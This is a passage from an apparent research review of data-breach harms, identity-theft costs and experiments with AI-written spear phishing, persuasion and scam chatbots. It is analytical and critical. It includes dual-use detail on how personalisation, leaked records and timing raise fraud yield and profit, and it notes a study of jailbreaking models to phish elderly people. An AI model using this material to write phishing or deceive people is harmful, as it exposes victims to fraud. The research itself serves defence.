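The study covered breaches of at least 10 million records, which came to 19 events after merging those close together. For each event, it compared the typical monthly number of victims in the six months before with that in a six-month window afterward. Because victims take time to notice a theft, the study tested delays of zero to eight months before the start of the later window. With a delay of one or two months, the number of victims was higher by about 175,000 to 190,000 a month, a statistically significant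 rise. The same test around months without a large breach found no significant rise.

The result is weaker than it looks because the surveys don't cover every month. Alkarmi and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming a steady rate of change from one survey to the next. This hides any sudden jump between surveys, so for a breach that fell in a gap, the comparison partly measures the assumed rate of change. Only two of the nine delays gave a significant result. The number of victims also fell between the 2016 and 2018 surveys, from 25.6 million to 23.5 million, even though the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, one of the largest ever, became public in between.

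The estimated cost of each theft includes the money the victim never got back, legal and medical expenses, and the time spent sorting out the problem, valued at the average wage. In 2021 dollars, the average cost per victim fell from $1,110 in 2008 to $244 in 2018. During this period, American payment cards got chips, which made them harder to copy, and banks became better at detecting fraud. A change in how the survey chose its sample may explain part of the drop.

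Each breach has a low and a high estimate. The low estimate counts only the rise in victims during the six-month window. For Equifax, that was 179,889 extra victims a month, or 1,079,334 in total. At $244.40 per victim, the cost was $263.8 million. The high estimate assumes that stolen records continue to be used for fraud but lose 20% of their usefulness each month, which gives 6.95 million victims and a cost of $1.72 billion.

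| Breach | Records exposed | Company's settlement | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland (payment processor), 2009 | 130 million | $107 million | $592.7 million | $179.1 billion |
| Target (retailer), 2013 | 40 million | $18.5 million | $305.8 million | $4.06 billion |
| Equifax (credit bureau), 2017 | 147 million | up to $700 million | $263.8 million | $1.72 billion |

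The high estimates depend on the number of victims per leaked record. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated this rate by dividing all identity theft victims in a month by the pool of leaked records, which assumes that every theft began with a breach. But some thieves steal wallets instead, and about 74% of victims didn't know how the thief had obtained their data. For Heartland, the method implies 171.8 million victims from 130 million records, though the whole country had about 11.7 million identity theft victims in the 2008 survey and 16.6 million in 2012. The high estimate for Equifax isn't impossible in this way, but it comes from the same method and is best read as an upper limit.

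### Market saturation

Equifax lost more records than Heartland, yet both of its cost estimates are lower. Alkarmi and colleagues say this is partly because by 2017 criminals already had data on so many Americans that another copy of the same details added little.

They also built a model of the process. Each breach reaches some people for the first time and some whose data are already out, and the second group keeps growing. In its simplest form, the share of people still unexposed after a breach is:

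share unexposed before × exp(−1.75 × 0.8 × records ÷ population)

The 1.75 accounts for unreported breaches, and the 0.8 for records that don't belong to a separate person. Suppose a country of 250 million people has three breaches of 100 million records each. The formula gives about 107 million newly exposed people for the first breach, 61 million for the second and 35 million for the third. When Alkarmi and colleagues counted newly exposed people instead of records, the number of victims stayed roughly proportional to that count.

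Other figures, from poor sources, also fit the idea that most people's data are already out. ConsumerAffairs' *Consumers trying harder to avoid identity theft after crimes jumped* reports that only 19% of respondents to a survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that helps victims, had received no breach notice in 2024. Nearly half of them said they had been victims at least twice that year, so they were clearly not typical Americans. Latest News Todays' *Social Security number leaked?* describes how leaked lists were checked against the internal records of SentiLink, a fraud-detection company. Somebody had attempted identity theft against 97% of the people whose Social Security numbers were circulating widely, but against only 2.1% of the people whose data came from voter registration forms. These figures count attempts rather than successful thefts, and the two groups may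 have differed in other ways.

Saturation could explain the falling yield, but so could better fraud detection. The number of leaked records also grew much faster than the number of victims, which lowers the ratio whatever the cause.

The saturation argument applies best to fixed identifiers. A criminal learns nothing new from a second copy of a Social Security number. But a list of last month's hotel bookings is new information even to a criminal who already has every guest's name, address and date of birth, and those older details make it easier to find the guest and sound genuine. Saturation could therefore reduce the added risk of identity theft from each new breach without reducing the added risk of scams. No study has tested this directly.

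### What happened after the South Carolina breach

The 2012 South Carolina breach allowed a cleaner comparison than the surveys because it affected most people in one state and very few in neighboring states. A hacker got into the Department of Revenue with employee logins stolen by phishing and took 3.8 million Social Security numbers and the details of 3.3 million bank accounts. Mikhed and Vogan used a 5% sample of American credit files to compare South Carolina residents with people in Georgia and North Carolina. The three groups had followed similar trends before the breach.

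In the quarter of the breach, residents' odds of signing up for credit monitoring were 48 times those of people in the neighboring states. Their odds of freezing their credit, which makes it hard to open an account in someone's name because lenders can't see the person's file, were 34 times as high. Most residents never signed up for monitoring, even though the state had offered a year of it free. Most of the extra activity ended within two or three quarters. People across the state line who saw the same television news but had lost no data did almost nothing.

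According to *Does Experience Matter?*, people who had previously suffered fraud or come close to it were more likely than others to freeze their credit after Equifax announced its breach in 2017. The people who respond to a breach notice are therefore not a random group, which is another reason to be careful with surveys that compare notified people with everyone else.

Mikhed and Vogan found little sign of actual harm. Residents did not fall behind on their cards or open new ones more often than their neighbors, and their balances hardly changed. They were also no more likely to place an extended fraud alert on their file, which requires a police report. Mikhed and Vogan suggest that many residents may have suffered no further losses in the roughly three years the credit data cover.

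This is the best evidence that a very large breach can be followed by little visible identity theft, but it has gaps. The freezes and monitoring may have prevented some thefts. Extended alerts would miss most of the rest, since only 7% of American identity theft victims in 2021 went to the police, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Credit files also record loans and cards but not bank transfers. If a caller had used a resident's stolen tax details to pose as the Department of Revenue and persuaded her to send her savings, these data might not have shown it.

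## How many more people click when a language model writes the message

Surveys and credit files don't show which message led to a loss, so researchers send harmless test emails and measure how many people click. In the largest test of AI-written spear phishing so far, about 10% of university staff clicked on emails that language models had written for them individually, while about 4% clicked on generic emails. In a much smaller test, the figures were 54% and 12%. Both tests used public information about the recipients rather than leaked data, and models much less capable than those of late 2026.

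### The test on 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues describe the larger test in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a paper for USENIX Security in August 2026. They emailed 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators and technicians, as part of one of the university's regular phishing exercises for staff.

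A web search turned up public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 employees, mostly about their work. The other 3,731 could get only a generic email. There were four kinds of email:

- **AI-written spear phishing (3,310 people).** Language models summarized what the search had found about each person and wrote an email to match, typically a conference invitation or a request to collaborate.
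- **Human-written spear phishing (100 people).** A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing to them.
- **AI-written generic phishing (2,165 people).** OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one invitation to a survey about communication at the university.
- **Human-written generic phishing (2,166 people).** The researchers adapted a password-reset notice from earlier exercises.

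A week before the first phishing email, the researchers told all staff that an exercise was coming, but not exactly when. They also sent links to training material and asked staff to delete anything suspicious. This warning probably lowered the click rates. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them.

On the other hand, the university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter, so the test shows how people respond to emails that reach them. A criminal might lose some emails to spam filters. The difference may be small, as the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers ran them through it.

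| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Human-written spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| AI-written generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Human-written generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper's main results are click rates of 10.0%, 24.2%, 3.7% and 4.1%. The 10.0%, for AI-written spear phishing, is a share of emails sent, while the other three are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the rate for AI-written spear phishing was 10.4%.

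### How much of the difference comes from personalization

Czybik and colleagues write that personalization raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, gives a factor of 2.4. The lower figure matches the click rate for AI-written spear phishing divided by the rate for the human-written generic email (10.0% / 4.1%). The higher figure matches the rate for all spear phishing, including human-written emails, divided by the rate for all generic emails (10.8% / 3.9%).

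Both ratios probably overstate what AI personalization adds. They compare people who have a public profile with a group made up mostly of people who don't, and those without one were less likely to click even on a generic email. Only 3.6% of staff without public information clicked on it, compared with 5.9% of staff with it, possibly because more of those without it seldom read their university email.

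For comparison, the researchers sent generic emails to 600 people picked at random from those with public information. Of the 264 who received the AI-written version, 18 clicked (6.8%), as did 14 of the 283 who received the human-written one (4.9%). The combined rate was 5.9%, so the 10.4% for AI-written spear phishing is about 1.8 times as high. Personalization added between four and five clicks per 100 emails delivered.

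A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker when the comparison is only with the AI-written generic email, because 18 clicks is a small number and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The generic emails also show that fluent writing alone did little to increase clicks. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than the small ones that wrote the spear phishing emails, but its survey invitation did no better than an old password-reset template. Two 2024 exercises at the same university, both with human-written password notices, had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%.

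### Why people with the most public information clicked least

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile the model had written about them. Those with the longest profiles were the least likely to click. The generic rates in this table combine both generic emails and are based on only about 180 people per group.

| Length of profile | AI-written spear phishing | Generic emails | Gain from personalization |
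|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | about 7 points |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | about 5 points |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | about 1 point |

The researchers think this happened because the model used long profiles badly. When it had only a few facts about a person, it repeated them in the email, but when it had many, it paraphrased them and drifted toward general themes, which made the email less specific to the recipient.

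The generic emails give this some support. People with long profiles clicked on them about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to be more careful in general. But the measured differences between the emails seem too small to cut the click rate in half. The typical email to someone with a long profile reused 17% of the words in the profile, compared with 18% in the other two groups.

The recipients' experience may also matter. People with long public profiles at a university are often professors, who regularly get unsolicited conference invitations and offers to collaborate. They may have learned to ignore such emails, including those that mention their work. A password notice or a staff survey wouldn't reveal this habit. The researchers couldn't check this explanation because they recorded clicks anonymously and had no demographic data.

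The human writer did far better with the same information. Because only 99 people received a human-written email, the true click rate for those emails could be from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10.4%. This suggests that the models were limited more by their choice of what to mention than by the amount of information they had.

A web search on a professor returns pages of material, and the model has to work out which part would make the professor click. A leaked hotel booking contains only a few facts, and the most useful one, an upcoming stay, is obvious. If the researchers' explanation is right, even a weak model may do better with booking records than with a long biography. This is an inference, as neither test used such records.

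### The test on 101 volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report the smaller test in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published in February 2026. They recruited 101 people through flyers on university campuses and messages to university email groups, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. Participants stated their affiliation and field when they signed up. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails but didn't mention phishing or click tracking.

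They assigned the participants at random to four groups of about 25. All the emails contained a harmless link to a survey.

| Email | How the researchers produced it | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Text of an old spam email, reworked until email programs accepted it | 3 | 12% |
| Human expert | Invitation to a research project with a deadline, apparently from a leading researcher | 13 | 54% |
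| AI | Software searched for public information on each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to them individually | 14 | 54% |
| AI with human help | As above, but two of the researchers checked each email and corrected some | 14 | 56% |

The AI emails clearly beat the control. Their tie with the human experts' emails is much less certain because the groups were so small. The data are consistent with a difference of up to nearly 28 percentage points in either direction.

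A mistake also affected the expert emails. In 11 of the 24, the link appeared in an expanded form that the researchers hadn't intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (72%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). If the expanded link helped, the experts' overall click rate of 54% is higher than their intended email would have achieved.

The human experts in this smaller test designed an invitation to a cross-disciplinary project that would appeal to people in many fields, while the AI software looked up each participant separately. In Braunschweig, the human wrote to each recipient individually and got more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI. The tie in the smaller test could be due to a better model, a less personal human email or chance.

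Adding human help to the AI emails made little difference to how many people clicked. The researchers edited the text of about half of the emails in that group, mostly by changing a word or two. Checking and editing took about two minutes and 40 seconds per email, compared with 34 minutes to research and write one entirely by hand.

Some summaries of the study get the comparison wrong. *AI Phishing vs Traditional Phishing*, an article on the website of the security company Adaptive Security, contrasts the 54% for AI with 12% for "traditional, human-crafted phishing". The 12% is the click rate for the reworked spam, and the emails written by human experts also got 54%.

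*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier experiment with 112 people, in which click rates reached 44% for emails by GPT-4 and 79% for emails by human experts. The AI rate was higher in the later experiment, but comparing the two is a poor way to measure how fast models are improving, because the experts' rate fell from 79% to 54%. Human skill is unlikely to have declined that much within a year or two, so the participants and the emails must also have differed.

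### Why the click rates are so far apart

The control emails suggest that Heiding's volunteers were more likely than the Braunschweig staff to click on any email. Their click rate was 12%, about three times the generic rate in Braunschweig, although it is based on only three clicks. The volunteers had just agreed to receive emails for a study, while the Braunschweig staff had just read a warning about phishing.

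The volunteers were also easier for the AI software to profile because they had stated their field and affiliation, which distinguished them from other people with the same name. Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of the resulting profiles to be accurate and sufficient, and 4% described the wrong person. In Braunschweig, the software started from an email address alone and used small open-weight models. The Braunschweig team got better profiles when it tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people.

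The content of the emails probably suited the volunteers too. Many were at universities and interested in research, and the emails offered them research opportunities. One participant said they were applying for similar programs.

For an ordinary employee, the Braunschweig rates are a better guide. The 54% is best read as what can happen when the sender knows roughly who the recipient is and what they hope for. Some victims of leaked data may be in that position, such as a customer expecting a refund email from a company that has just had a breach.

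### Newer trials

The click rates in Heiding's paper had already appeared in a December 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Trials with newer models exist, but they are small.

Maroni (2026), in *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's 2025 model. Eight of 28 students clicked on a personalized email, compared with one of 27 who received a generic one. Maroni did not assign the students at random. Those in the personalized group had signed up through a form and knew that a message might come, while the university's IT department supplied the names for the generic group. The generic emails also went out about three weeks later.

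Five of the personalized emails used the wrong name, and nobody clicked on those. Maroni concludes that a correct name is essential. That is plausible, but with only five emails, there is about a one in six chance that nobody would have clicked even if the name made no difference.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers. Twelve volunteers clicked, a rate of 11% per person and 4.5% per email. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show whether AI writing led to more clicks.

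In September 2026, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) still described the Braunschweig test as the closest comparison to its own study, which only asked people what they would do with an email. No known field trial has used one of the strongest models of late 2026.

Czybik and colleagues argue that their 10% is a lower bound, because better models should write more convincing emails, and they treat the human writer's 24% as the upper bound. The lower bound is reasonable for people who receive an email without a warning. The upper bound is doubtful, because a model could do better than one researcher with seven minutes per email, especially if it can spend longer on the research.

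### What a click costs

In Braunschweig, the researchers spent $20 on web searches and estimated the cost of renting a graphics processor for about 50 hours at $100. That makes $120 for 4,010 emails, or about 3 cents each. At a click rate of 10%, each click cost about 30 cents. (The paper also mentions a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who received AI-written spear phishing, which would make it 45 cents.)

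The human writer needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails. Czybik and colleagues don't estimate the cost of this time, but Heiding and colleagues use two hourly wages in their own calculations, $34.55 (the US average in January 2024) and $2.25 (their figure for the world average).

| Writer | Cost per 100 emails | Clicks per 100 emails | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | $3 | 10 | $0.30 |
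| Human at $2.25 an hour | $26 | 24 | $1.09 |
| Human at $34.55 an hour | $403 | 24 | $16.80 |

The AI emails are more than 50 times cheaper per click at the American wage, but less than four times cheaper at the world average wage. Many fraudsters work where labor is cheap, so the smaller figure may better reflect their savings.

Cost per click also doesn't account for the limited supply of good targets. A criminal with a list of 100 rich customers can email each one only so many times. Writing by hand yields about 14 more clicks from such a list. Each extra click costs about $1.70 if labor costs $2.25 an hour, or about $29 if it costs $34.55 an hour. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much money a click brings in.

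Heiding and colleagues estimate this with a simple model. The expected profit from one email is:

profit = m × p × q − w × t − C

Here m is the money a successful fraud brings in, p is the chance that the recipient clicks, and q is the chance that a click leads to a payment. The criminal's hourly wage in other work is w, t is the time spent on the email, and C covers costs such as computing. They set m at $136, based on an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q in phishing, so they borrowed one from legitimate online marketing, where a typical 2.35% of visits lead to a sale, with a range of 0.6% to 7.9% across industries.

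At the AI's 54% click rate, an email brings in an average of $1.72 ($136 × 0.538 × 0.0235). One minute of labor at the American wage costs 58 cents and other costs add 5 cents, leaving a profit of about $1.09 per email, or $66 an hour.

At the Braunschweig click rate of 10.4%, the same email brings in only 33 cents, and the criminal earns about $18 an hour less than in an ordinary American job but about $15 an hour more than the world average wage. The fully automated Braunschweig system didn't need the minute of labor, and without it each email would earn roughly ten times what it costs.

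Heiding and colleagues also conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Part of that gain comes from counting 15 minutes of labor for every control email, as if somebody wrote each one separately. In practice, a spammer writes one email and sends it to a million people.

For most criminals, the alternative to a personalized AI email is a generic one that costs almost nothing. By the Braunschweig figures, personalizing 100 emails costs about $3 and brings in four to five more clicks than generic ones would, or about 66 cents per extra click. In Heiding's model, a click is worth $3.20, or 82 cents with the lowest rate for q, so personalization is still narrowly profitable under the pessimistic assumption.

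Heiding and colleagues estimate that their tool took 260 hours to build, which would cost about $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wage. At the world average wage and the middle value for q, they calculate that a criminal would recover this after 9,878 emails. With the Braunschweig click rate, it would take about 66,000. Building such a tool probably costs less now, because language models write much of the code, as they did for the operator who used AI to develop a shop for stolen cards. Criminals can also share tools or sell them to one another.

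### From a click to a loss

In these tests, the link led to a harmless page. A real victim would still have to type in a password or card number, and the criminal would have to turn it into money before the victim or the bank noticed.

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this later stage for real phishing in *Sunrise to Sunset*, working with a major financial company that phishers often impersonate. Many fake pages load logos and other files from the company's real website, so the company could see when somebody visited one and sometimes match the visitor to a customer account. Between October 2018 and September 2019, the researchers recorded 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages. At least 7.42% gave away their login details and later had a fraudulent transaction on their account.

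Of 1,000 people with public information who receive an AI-written spear phishing email, about 104 click. If 7.42% of those suffer fraud, there would be about eight victims, compared with about four for a generic email. At 3 cents per AI-written email, the criminal would spend about $4 per victim.

The sketch combines two studies of different people, and the link between them is weak. Oest and colleagues studied mass phishing in the name of one financial company, before criminals had chatbots. Someone who believes a personalized email may also be more willing to fill in the form that follows, but a person who clicks on a conference invitation out of curiosity has no reason to enter a bank password. It isn't known which effect is larger, so personalization could multiply losses by more or less than it multiplies clicks.

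Average click rates also don't show how unevenly victims are spread across phishing attacks. In Oest's data, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. Criminals can try many emails, drop the ones that fail and keep sending the best one. Researchers usually test a single version of each kind, as in Braunschweig, where everyone in a generic group got the same text. A criminal who keeps improving a campaign may do considerably better than the averages in these tests.

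Some clicks come from security programs that open links automatically to check them. Maroni found three such visits among the personalized emails and one among the generic ones, and excluded them. Counting them would have changed the result noticeably, because the test had only eight real clicks.

Click counts also leave out people who reply to the email instead of opening the link. Three people replied to Maroni's personalized emails, and nobody replied to the generic ones. Two of the three pointed out a mistake, such as the wrong name, and the third had recognized the email as phishing. None of them had fallen for it, but a scammer who wants a conversation could still use a reply that corrects a name.

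## What personal details and long conversations add to persuasion

A language model can help a fraudster write fluently, mention facts about the recipient, and keep a conversation going indefinitely. The click tests couldn't fully separate the effect of fluency from that of personal facts, and they ended when the recipient opened the link. Other experiments have varied the amount of personal detail or let people chat with a model for days, but most measured opinions or stated intentions rather than how people responded to messages in their own inboxes.

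### Fluent text

Fluency alone seems to add little persuasive power, as the generic emails in Braunschweig suggested. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds insufficient evidence that models are more or less persuasive than people overall.

In a pilot study by Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024), *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, GPT-4 and a group of cybersecurity students wrote spear phishing texts for 25 volunteers, who ranked the messages and marked the ones they would have clicked on. The estimated probability of a click was 28% for GPT-4's messages and 21% for the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance. The volunteers correctly guessed whether a message came from AI 52% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

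Fluency probably helps more when the criminal writes badly or doesn't speak the victim's language. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), workers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia said they use ChatGPT to polish their drafts and translate them into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French.

### How much workplace detail helps

The most direct evidence on how the amount of personal detail affects persuasion comes from *Engineered Persuasion*, the September 2026 survey of 180 US workers. Each participant gave their name, workplace, job title and duties, a coworker's first name, and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails for them, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants, who knew the phishing was simulated, rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete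 the email or report it.

| What the model knew | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Participants would have opened the link in almost a third of the plainest emails, even though they knew every email was phishing. The percentages therefore don't indicate real click rates, but the differences between the levels are still informative. Only adding the coworker and the project clearly changed the share of links people would open. Adding a name, job title and duties raised it by about four points, which could be chance.

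The researchers let GPT-4o choose the sender. In 300 of the 358 emails at the top level, the sender was a named person who mentioned the coworker, and participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of these. The other 58 came from a department or from a person who didn't mention the coworker. By subtraction, participants would have opened the link in only about 12 of these, or 21%, which is lower than the rate for the plainest emails. The sample of 58 is small, and the researchers didn't assign senders at random, but the result suggests that the same facts can help or fail depending on who seems to be writing.

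People were also less likely to say they would report the more detailed emails. Among emails whose links they would not have opened, the share they would have reported fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, and the share they would simply have deleted rose from 14% to 20%. Employers learn about phishing from such reports, so a personalized campaign might run longer before anyone warned the rest of the staff, though the survey couldn't test this.

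Participants also explained why they found certain emails the most or least convincing. They mentioned personal relevance 329 times, and in a third of these cases it counted against the email, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person received a request about lesson plans but doesn't write any. Some emails with correct details were still unconvincing. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, and some participants would have expected the request on Microsoft Teams or by phone.

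A pilot by Francia and colleagues, with 25 volunteers, only hints that the kind of detail matters too. The estimated chance of a click was 38% for messages about the volunteer's job, 19% for messages about a hobby and 17% for messages about something they owned and had recently shown on social media. One possible reason is that a message about work often concerns something the recipient has to deal with, while a message about a hobby is only an offer. If so, a leaked order or booking may be more useful to a criminal than a list of interests from someone's browsing history.

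### Emails built from Instagram posts

Public social media posts are closer to behavioral data than a job title is, because they show where people went and what they did. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, collected public posts from 200 Instagram users and had five language models write nearly 18,000 phishing emails based on them, but did not send any. After 10 to 15 posts per person, more posts added little new information.

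Seventy other people then rated how suspicious a small selection of emails seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half saw three AI-written emails, and the other half saw three real targeted phishing emails from an industry database. Everyone also saw two ordinary emails from the archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The average suspicion was 2.75 for the AI-written emails and 4.44 for the real phishing emails. The people who saw the AI-written emails found them slightly less suspicious than the ordinary ones, which averaged 3.11 in that group.

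Emails that seemed more personal aroused less suspicion. Personalization was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious AI-written emails and in two of the ten least suspicious.

These ratings probably make the AI look better than it is, because much real phishing is crude and easy to beat. When Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had language models assess nearly 4,000 real phishing emails, the models judged only 51% to be naturally written, compared with almost all of the AI-written ones.

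A bigger problem is that the raters did not know the people the emails were meant for. The AI-written emails contained between 17 and 50 names, places and similar details, but only one or two came from the target's own posts, and the models had made up most of the others. The raters had no reason to doubt an invented friend or event, but the target would often notice. In the pilot with text messages, one recipient recognized a message as fake because "there's no Mike at work." A model given a leaked hotel booking would need to invent less.

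### The dispute over personalized arguments

Many more experiments have tested whether personal information helps a model change people's opinions, usually about politics, and their results disagree. The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 900 people debated a social or political question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

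When GPT-4 had personal details about a participant, the odds that the participant agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than after a debate with a human who lacked those details. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was 22%, which could be chance. Human debaters did no better with the details than without them.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal facts shows what personalization adds. The original paper reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but that result came from a calculation error, according to Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 49%, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (P = 0.07). The debates therefore show that GPT-4 with personal facts can beat human debaters, but they don't settle how much the facts contributed.

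In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no gain from tailoring messages to the reader. GPT-4 wrote short messages on four political issues, some tailored to as many as nine of the reader's traits. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the best generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Using more traits didn't help. Messages tailored to the wrong traits moved opinion by only 3.12 points, clearly less than the generic ones.

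People aged 46 or older were more persuaded by the tailored messages than younger people were, which is relevant to fraud even though the experiment did not study it.

Teeny and Matz cautioned against treating this as proof that AI can't make personalized persuasion work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, noting that their own study had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

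Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments so far, with 19 models and 76,977 adults in the UK, and found that using personal information made the models slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they report that the several methods they tried added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and none added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

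Outside politics, the results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies, and personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse in both. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which messages matched to the reader's personality did better than generic ones, though the gains were often small and varied by trait.

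Since the correction, the two sides are closer than they first appeared. The debate experiment is consistent with personal facts adding a lot to persuasion or nothing, while the much larger British experiments suggest they add a little. The evidence that wrong details reduce persuasion is more consistent, and it matches what the American workers said about phishing emails.

### A booking number as false proof of identity

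Most of these experiments gave the model general facts about a person, such as age and politics. These can help a model choose an argument, but knowing them doesn't show that a caller is genuine, because millions of people share them. An order number or the dates of a hotel stay can pass as proof, because normally only the customer and the company know them. A data breach can give fraudsters these details without the customer noticing, which makes them unreliable as proof.

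A leak can make correct personal details much weaker evidence that a caller is genuine, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hotel's guests receive 100 calls in the hotel's name, 50 from the hotel and 50 from fraudsters. All the genuine callers know the dates of the guest's stay, and one fraudster guesses them correctly. A guest who hears the right dates is then talking to the hotel in 50 out of 51 cases, or 98%. Now suppose the bookings leak and 40 of the 50 fraudsters have a copy. Callers now give the right dates in 90 calls, of which 50 are genuine, so the guest should be only 56% sure, but one who doesn't know about the leak will still feel 98% sure.

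The American survey partly fits this account. Names and job titles, which anyone can look up, made little difference, while a coworker and a shared project are things an outsider wouldn't normally know. But participants had typed in these details themselves a few minutes earlier, so they knew how the sender had got them and couldn't take them as proof of identity. The survey may therefore understate the effect of such details in a real inbox.

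Private details can also make a message less convincing. One volunteer in the text message pilot distrusted a message about their studio equipment because they had never mentioned the equipment online. A detail seems to reassure people only if the supposed sender would have a good reason to know it. This makes leaked company records more useful to a criminal than facts from a web search, because the criminal can write in the name of the company that held the record.

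Leaked records also help scammers time their messages. Francia and colleagues note that a person expecting a parcel is likely to fall for a fake shipping update. With a file of recent orders, a scammer can pick out these people instead of relying on a mass mailing to reach them by luck.

Investment fraud relies more on argument than on proof, because a fake broker has to convince the victim that an investment will make money. The political experiments may be a better guide here, including the result that models persuaded best when they packed a conversation with factual claims. In the British experiments, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which would not deter a criminal.

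No known experiment has tested these ideas with leaked behavioral data on real targets. The experiments described here used public posts, survey answers or details that participants supplied.

### A week of chatting with a scam bot

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to do the work. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made the first contact and slowly built trust. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

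All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to draft a reply based on the chat so far. None described a system that built trust without human workers. They said trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model, though Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as model prices fall.

To test whether a model could do the job, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both were people. One was a staff member at the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It kept summaries of earlier chats, waited before answering, made small typing errors and messaged again after a long silence.

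The volunteers trusted the program significantly more than the human partner on an overall score averaged from three questionnaires (p = 0.007), most clearly for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The difference on the reliability questions could have been due to chance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the program, compared with 18% for the human.

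The volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the program. Several described it as a good listener, and one called the experience "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided they were not. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which one.

This is weak evidence that AI is better than real scammers. Among 22 people, 46% and 18% are about ten people and four. The human partners were university staff who did this as part of their regular work and lacked a scammer's months of practice, and the researchers expect real criminals to do better. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the program recommended a productivity tool, so the choice of app may explain some of the gap. It is safer to conclude that a 2025 program could keep up a false friendship for a week with people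 who had agreed to chat every day.

Installing a free app is also very different from sending money, and trust doesn't necessarily lead to payment. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people chatted with a model about giving to charity. Changing the model's emotional language or personality changed how much people trusted it, but had no consistent effect on what they donated.

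### Is long contact enough?

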